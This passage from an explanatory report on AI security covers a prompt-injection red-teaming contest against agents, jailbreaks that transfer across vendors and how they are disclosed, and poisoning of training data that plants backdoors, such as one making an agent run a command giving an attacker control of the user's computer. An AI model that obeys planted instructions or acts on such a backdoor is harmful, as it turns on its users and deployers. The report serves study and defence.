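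Attacks succeeded 4.82 percent of the time in the tool scenarios, 3.13 percent in the computer-use scenarios and 2.51 percent in the coding scenarios. The order varied by model; Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in the computer-use scenarios, where 16.2 percent of attacks succeeded. The coding scenarios used records of real coding sessions, which may have resembled the companies' safety training more closely than the simulated tools did.

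The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates at which agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply passed the check in about half of those. The figures imply that Opus 4.5 took a harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts, four times its headline rate. An attacker who only wants a file deleted may not care whether the user finds out.

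In other ways, the contest made attacks easier than usual. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action the agent had to take, including details a real attacker would have to discover. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the extra filters some of them use around their models, and most models ran without their extended reasoning mode.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because a more skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant, and one who did not need concealment would succeed more often. The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting thefts.

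Effort was also uneven. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, and contestants chose which models and scenarios to attack. This unevenness probably did not determine the ranking of models, since most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers.

### Moving attacks to other models

After the contest, the researchers chose 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran these attacks unchanged on all 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images. Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5 percent of the attacks working. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B did worst, at 53 percent. These rates are higher than in the contest because every attack in the test had already worked at least once.

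The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (same model again) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on each |
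| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in this test. It had done worst in the contest, but only 45 percent of the rerun attacks worked on it.

Attacks that had succeeded once often failed when repeated, even on the same model. Half or more of these attacks worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Compared with that, success rates of 44 to 81 percent on other companies' models are very high.

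Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. There are two other possible explanations. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the few scenarios in which anyone beat it, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Contestants could also refine an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus 4.5, which would explain why it worked on the weaker ones too. A fairer comparison would use attacks from the same scenarios for every model.

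Attacks collected from a weak model are a poor test of a strong one. A company that tested Opus 4.5 only with the 276 Qwen attacks would have found essentially no weaknesses in it. Gray Swan judged it safe to publish 95 of the attacks on Qwen because they had worked on none of the closed models. It gave the full collection only to the UK and US institutes.

### One template in 21 scenarios

The researchers also looked for universal attacks. They used a language model to convert each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped attacks whose numbers were very similar. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four smaller groups covered three to eight scenarios each.

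One contestant wrote all 63 attacks, so the template is poor evidence of how easily attackers find such a method. Nine models failed on almost the same text, which is good evidence that models share a weakness. The template's success rate can't be calculated from these attacks because the grouping left out failed attempts.

The choice of broader strategy mattered less. The researchers sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, whose average success rates ranged only from 1.6 to 4.3 percent. Different strategies worked best in different settings, though one ranked near the top against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

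### Later rounds and newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones in the contest. Anthropic, for example, announced two more in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gray Swan held further rounds of the contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week challenge in which people attack agents in the software that companies deploy.

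Companies now report results on a benchmark that grew out of this work. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far. Claude Opus 5 beat it in July, according to figures from Anthropic's system card that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 2.6 percent against Mythos 5, and 16.5 percent against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0 to 43.9 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's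 most robust model yet on this benchmark.

These are large improvements, but the benchmark may overstate the progress of the companies that take part. Gray Swan gives each partner the contest attacks on its own models so that the partner can make those models more robust. A company that trains on those attacks may improve more against similar attacks than against new kinds.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But a test of this size can miss vulnerabilities. If Opus 5 were vulnerable in 2.3 percent of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no failures about 5 percent of the time.

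By autumn 2026, fewer than 1 percent of attacks carried over from the contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable automated attackers could beat even the most robust models. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attacker trained against one leading model also succeeded against six others.

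### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Even a success rate of 0.5 percent adds up quickly over repeated attempts. By the formula used earlier, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. With 1,000 attempts, it is about 99 percent. Dziemian and colleagues note that agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day, though only the hostile ones count as attempts.

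However, attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the 0.5 percent is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time in one scenario out of ten, and no attack works in the other nine. The average is still 0.5 percent, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario would have only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

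Published results for repeated attempts can be compared with the formula. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from another Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Schneier quotes the other figures.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
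| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of attempts. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios would produce this pattern. But 63 percent is still more than 13 times the rate for a single attempt, so a report that gives only the single-attempt rate leaves out most of the danger from a persistent attacker.

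The formula's estimate can also be too low, because an attacker who studies each failure may improve later attempts, which a fixed list of attacks cannot capture. The formula also doesn't account for a company noticing repeated attacks and blocking the sender, which can make the estimate too high.

### How much depends on training

Dziemian and colleagues see the universal template and the transfer results as signs of a weakness in instruction following itself. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the more cautious claim that the universal attacks "potentially" exploit weaknesses that the models share.

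The large differences between models are the main reason for caution. Attackers' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times their rate against Opus 4.5. General ability explains little of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

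Models also improve quickly between versions. Only 16 percent of the rerun attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because it was not in the contest and nobody had adapted an attack to it.

Reflection tested one fixed attack against 11 open-weight models in two sets of tasks. Success rates ranged from zero to 45.4 percent. On one set, the attack worked 17.9 percent of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash but never in 949 trials against its successor, V4.1 Flash. A short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in outside material reduced the rate against another model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4 to 1.1 percent.

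A fixed attack is an easy test, however. It succeeded against Reflection's model, Beam, in fewer than 4 percent of trials even without the extra instruction. When Gray Swan ran a persistent automated attacker against Beam, single attempts rarely worked, but in several kinds of test, including planted instructions, the attacker could succeed in most scenarios by trying repeatedly. Training aimed at this weakness does not always work either. Meta built SecAlign-70B to resist planted instructions, but the contest still yielded 217 successful attacks on it for the transfer test, compared with 44 on Opus 4.5.

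The evidence fits a shared weakness that training can greatly reduce, but it is still unclear whether training could remove it. Dziemian and colleagues blame instruction-following "architectures" in one place and instruction-following training in another, and the two have different remedies. Better training might eventually end these attacks if the cause is how companies train their models. But if the cause is that commands and content reach the model through the same channel, some attacks should keep working until designers separate them. The contest can't settle which explanation is right because it included no model that keeps commands and content apart. Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, a stronger claim than these results can support.

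A company deploying an agent can limit the harm from attacks before this question is settled. After another public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed, Willison (2026) agreed that training seemed to be making these attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limits enforced outside the model, as in CaMeL.

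## Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whereas contestants in Gray Swan's contest hid instructions in material that an agent read for someone else. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally handles software flaws, published a notice about two of them.

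### The notice of April 2025

*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center numbered VU#667211, describes two jailbreaks that worked on different services with almost identical wording. The center took this as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". The first jailbreak used fictional framing, and the center listed eight services as affected: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second used indirect questioning and affected all of these except Meta AI. The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that attackers could use them to get help with drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware.

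The notice gives no success rates, model versions or numbers of attempts. The eight services also may not use eight independent models, since Microsoft has built Copilot on OpenAI's models. Even so, nearly the same wording worked on models from several companies that train their own, which is good evidence of a shared weakness.

The center told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI about the problem on 6 March, 50 days before it published. Meta had 38 days' warning and X, which was responsible for Grok, had 17. The notice has no entry for Microsoft. The center said that "various affected vendors" had sent statements and changed their services, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement and did not name the companies that had made changes.

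DeepSeek replied that its model had made up the internal settings it seemed to reveal, so the company considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The center marked DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the fictional framing, although the same notice lists DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek had denied that its model leaked information, but not that the jailbreak worked.

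A center set up to handle software flaws took on these jailbreaks because it already had a way to warn many companies about one problem. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute explains that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors have the same weakness. The center can check, and can contact all of them. Its usual tools fit jailbreaks less well, and its notice lists no CVE identifier and no fixed version of any product.

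### Why jailbreaks transfer

Companies train their language models separately, but on much of the same public text. They then train the models to refuse harmful requests, using examples that can't cover every way of wording a request. One explanation for jailbreaks is that unusual wording falls outside those examples. Different companies' training could easily have the same gaps.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that jailbreak transfer also has a deeper cause. If two models represent the same text in similar ways internally, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representation should exploit a similar flaw in the other's. They tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests,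 producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). Angell and colleagues then calculated two quantities for each prompt:

strength = the average of the ten scores

success = the highest of the ten scores.

Strength measures how reliably a jailbreak works, while success is the score of the highest-scoring answer it produced. If a model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.9, the prompt's strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9.

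To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal values at a point about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is

similarity = links that appear in both models' lists ÷ links that appear in either.

If the models had 50 of their 100 neighbours in common for every prompt, their similarity would be 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts were harmless, the models' training to refuse dangerous requests should have had little effect on the result.

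The researchers then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured the chance that a random prompt that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first than a random prompt that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 would mean strength was useless as a predictor, and 1 would mean it was perfect. Strength was never a weak predictor between highly similar models, but it was also a good predictor between some dissimilar ones. Similarity was more closely related to how well strength predicted success among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

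This measure shows whether stronger jailbreaks are more likely to transfer. It does not give a transfer rate, because strength could predict success very well even if only a few prompts worked on the second model. Models in the same family may share training data or descend from one another, so some of the similarity may come from a shared component. The tests used single prompts on open-weight models, whereas both jailbreaks in the CERT notice took several messages.

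Angell and colleagues also found that jailbreaks transferred at different rates when they changed how similar two models were, which supports their explanation. They conclude that training a model to refuse is not enough, and recommend separate classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs. A company can update a classifier without retraining the main model, but attacks can get past classifiers too, as EchoLeak did.

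### Attacks that stay with one model

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models as in their image experiments. Attacks on one model's internal values seldom worked on independently developed models, but they did work across 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had trained further on different data.

Gupta and colleagues also tested text attacks on models that accept both text and images. They targeted two models with each attack, then tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from zero to 100 percent, even for a single attack, and tended to be higher on models built on the same language model as the targets. Earlier studies had found that jailbreaks hidden in images hardly transferred between such models. Gupta and colleagues think image jailbreaks transfer poorly because each system has a different component for converting pictures for its language model,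 so an image acts more like a change to one model's internal values.

Text jailbreaks transfer between independently developed models, even though such models had very different internal values in Gupta's tests. These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues because the two studies measured similarity differently. Gupta and colleagues compared the values directly, so two models could look unrelated if one stored the same information in a rotated form. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts lay close together, which rotation doesn't change. A text jailbreak may need only this looser similarity, whereas an attack on internal values needs the values themselves to match.

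Gupta and colleagues caution that their attacks on internal values varied greatly between runs, and that their similarity measures have not been proven to predict transfer.

### One finder and no single patch

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on eight services has to report it to every company involved. Each company then has to develop its own fix, which may mean retraining the model, adding a classifier or watching for suspicious accounts. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) notes that many researchers report to only one developer or to none.

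It is also hard to tell when a company has fixed a jailbreak, because the same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on the next. Suppose a change to a model cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 30 to 3 percent. A tester who then tries it 20 times has a 54 percent chance of seeing every attempt fail, which would make the jailbreak look fixed. Even a success rate of zero for the reported wording would be little evidence that other wordings fail.

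In a case from June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it could not check nationalities quickly. On 1 July, the company restored general access to Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

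Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor and reports that models from other companies could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after the technique was blocked on Fable 5. Anthropic also thinks that probably no AI model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce, so even a successful repair may only increase the resources an attacker needs.

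### What FLARE-AI would change

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers didn't know which reporting systems existed, and the systems differed over which flaws they accepted. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The study found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

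The forms differed greatly. OpenAI's form on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE had 53. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the reporter had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to, which recipients need to know to decide what is urgent.

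The researchers built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that creates one report for many recipients. It has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone seeking unfixed flaws. It also directs people who find child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, because even submitting such material as evidence may be illegal.

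FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter names. This works well for a flaw in a known base model, but it can miss companies whose separately trained models share a weakness if the reporter never tested those models for it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its models. This could also miss companies whose models the reporter hadn't tested.

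The CERT Coordination Center could help fill it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI can pass reports to the center, whose staff can look for the same problem in other companies' products and arrange disclosure. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Confidentiality and a possible clearinghouse

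Even a good reporting form doesn't help if a company won't accept jailbreak reports or forbids the finder from telling anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both problems in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They found that among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific routes for reporting jailbreaks.

| Company | Route for jailbreak reports in August 2026 | Conditions |
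|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Open, unpaid programme | No confidentiality agreement, and finders may tell other companies |
| OpenAI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
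| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | None, because its programme excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable |

Barton-Cooper says he wrote to SpaceXAI's address in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. It is unclear whether the agreements for the paid programmes allow someone who finds a jailbreak affecting several companies to warn the others.

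Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now. Confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. The agreements should also let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Companies should also publish how they grade jailbreaks, accept reports year-round and regularly share jailbreak data with one another.

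As a later step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and alert all affected companies at the same time. It would keep the details confidential for a limited period, pay finders and publish how long each model's repairs took. This would spare finders from approaching each company and stop companies from grading their own failures. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, so the proposal would benefit researchers like them. Their descriptions of the current programmes are mostly easy to check against the companies' published terms.

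Google defends its approach by arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme would not suit this work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks, given a few examples. Both can be right, since blocking one class of jailbreaks does not remove the weakness those jailbreaks exploit.

### Who should receive the working method

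Telling every maker about a jailbreak helps because an attacker who fails on one model can switch to another. If only one company learns of the jailbreak and blocks it, the same method may keep working on other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of a test of how much it costs to jailbreak four leading models, describes frontier AI in its subtitle as only as safe as its weakest model.

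But each additional recipient could leak the method. If each of 30 recipients independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 percent. A leaked jailbreak can also stay useful for a long time. With ordinary software, companies can wait to publish details until a patch is available, but a jailbreak may never have a complete patch. Companies also can't update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

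How much to publish about a jailbreak depends partly on how hard the method is to find. Many people could think of fictional framing on their own, so keeping the general idea secret protects little. Secrecy matters more for a method that took specialists months to develop and gives access to dangerous knowledge. In either case, the companies need the exact prompts to test their fixes, while the public needs only a general description and a list of affected services. The CERT Coordination Center's notice roughly followed this division, but it did not make clear which services had changed.

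Some evaluators already separate the most serious jailbreaks from other faults in a model's behaviour. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request as security vulnerabilities, which Transluce reports to developers before publishing. But the policy's definition of a security vulnerability also requires a specific, feasible technical fix, which may not exist for a jailbreak that exploits a weakness shared by many models.

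### What companies have adopted

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use the agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also advised on FLARE-AI, but its success depends on whether developers act on the reports they receive.

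After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft has five levels, from 0 to 4. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique gets the full score for availability if it is public and zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential.

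None of the four scores counts how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. The scale could rate a jailbreak lower if it works on many models, because it measures how much the attacker gains over tools already available, including other public models. That makes sense for deciding how urgently one company should act, but a coordinator also needs to know how many companies to warn. Anthropic's draft allows assessors to raise the final level when a jailbreak has no quick remedy.

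In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, a researcher claims that jailbreaks he and colleagues from the Software Engineering Institute described in July still work on Anthropic's chatbots. He also says the company doesn't answer his emails. A clearinghouse that retested reported jailbreaks and published the results could settle whether they still work without releasing the prompts.

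## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens while a model is still learning, unlike a jailbreak, which works on a finished model. The first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a system that learned to recognise computer worms.

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developers can usually see in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

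### Three ways in

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples. Many companies skip pretraining and start from a base model that someone else has trained.

Attackers can poison training data at several points. Anyone can publish text on the web that a developer may later collect. Some public datasets list web addresses without storing the pages, so someone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. Companies often get the examples for later stages of training from outside contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied this route less.

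A company that downloads a base model also inherits any backdoor in it. Companies often build on other companies' models. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Nobody has suggested that Kimi K2.5 is poisoned, but at least one public model contains a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose pretraining gave it a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French.

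### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind.

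In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

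The researchers tested a harmless behaviour, in which a poisoned model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

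250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens, and the same documents made up 0.0035 percent of them. Their share of the largest model's training data was about 22 times smaller, yet the attack worked about as well. If an attacker had to control 0.1 percent of the training data, as previously assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

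One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with a different behaviour (switching from English to German) and in later training. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones they needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

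The researchers tried only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the minimum needed to make a model produce gibberish lies somewhere between 100 and 250. Other behaviours may need more. Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safeguards than produce gibberish. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

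Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them through collection and filtering. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a product. Studies published in 2026 examined both issues.

### From a web page to a harmful action

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in the public comments on web pages would reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments instead of posting any. They multiplied three rates:

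- 3.4 percent of pages had comments
- 71.9 percent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page
- 5.5 percent of those survived filtering.

About 0.13 percent of the pages an attacker tries would end up in the training data, so getting 250 in would take about 190,000 attempts. That is a lot of work for one person, but automation makes it feasible. The 0.13 percent estimate relies on one public set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that the archived pages don't show. Attackers could not use advertisements, because the archived pages don't include their text.

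Graf and colleagues tested what planted comments could do by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a competitor. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, the largest model preferred the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary training on instructions, the difference fell to 2.6 points, which could be noise. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

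A study of backdoors in agents found the opposite. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's computer. The study tested two triggers, ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request and a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The table shows how often an agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

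| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why larger models did better in one and worse in the other. Clean training might weaken a general preference but not a backdoor, because clean examples never activate the backdoor. Both studies used small models, so their trends may not hold for the largest ones.

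The attack by Hu and colleagues also needed far more than 250 documents, as a share of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4 percent of tasks, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the ordinary-text trigger with so few documents. It still suggests that planting a harmful action takes more poisoned documents than planting gibberish. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training data grows.

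### Applying the three tests

The three tests for a reported attack separate poisoning into different kinds according to where the poison is.

| What the attack relies on | Does it survive a change of model? | Does it survive a change of software? | What would a repair alter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in one company's fine-tuning data | No, if the new model learned from other data | Usually | That company's data and model |
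| Poison in a public dataset or base model | Only if the new model used the same dataset or base model | Usually | The source and every model built from it |
| Readiness to learn from a few examples | Yes, but the attacker must poison the new model's data too | Yes | How models learn |

Poison in one company's fine-tuning data is a system-specific flaw. The company can remove the bad examples and retrain from a copy of the model saved before they were used.

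Poison in a public dataset or a base model is a shared-component flaw, like the vulnerable server code that developers copied in the ShadowMQ case. It can be even harder to repair, because correcting the dataset doesn't fix models already trained on the old version. Each developer has to retrain or replace its model. A company may not know it is affected if the base model's developer never published a list of training data.

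AI models share a tendency to learn from only a few examples, which is a weakness. Souly and colleagues saw it in models they trained themselves and in models from Meta, OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI. A model without this tendency would learn few rare facts, because it would not learn anything that appeared only a few hundred times in its training data. Developers can control a model's training data more easily than how readily the model learns from it.

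### Records and filters

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This applies less to a company that downloads only the finished base model, since it can't inspect the training data.

Dataset publishers and developers can record where each document came from and when they collected it. They can also use checksums to detect whether a page has changed since then, including when someone else has bought its address. These records don't identify poison by themselves, but once someone finds it, developers can use them to find which other documents came from the same source and which models were trained on them. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone comment without an account, and comparing copies of a page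 from different dates to find newly added text. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. Graf and colleagues did not test how well any of these measures work.

Only someone with access to the training data can filter it. In one study, filters removed almost 95 percent of the planted comments that reached them, but they did not target poison specifically, since only 7.2 percent of ordinary comments survived. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed gibberish and similar poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

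An imperfect filter can stop a small attack. If it removed 60 percent of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expected this could plant more. Some older filters drop any example that makes the model less accurate, and a backdoor can get past them because it need not lower accuracy. On general tests, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5 percent, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

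### Testing a finished model

Anyone who has a model's files, including a company that has downloaded an open-weight model, can test it for backdoors. Customers who can use a model only through its maker's service can't run most of these tests and have to rely on the maker.

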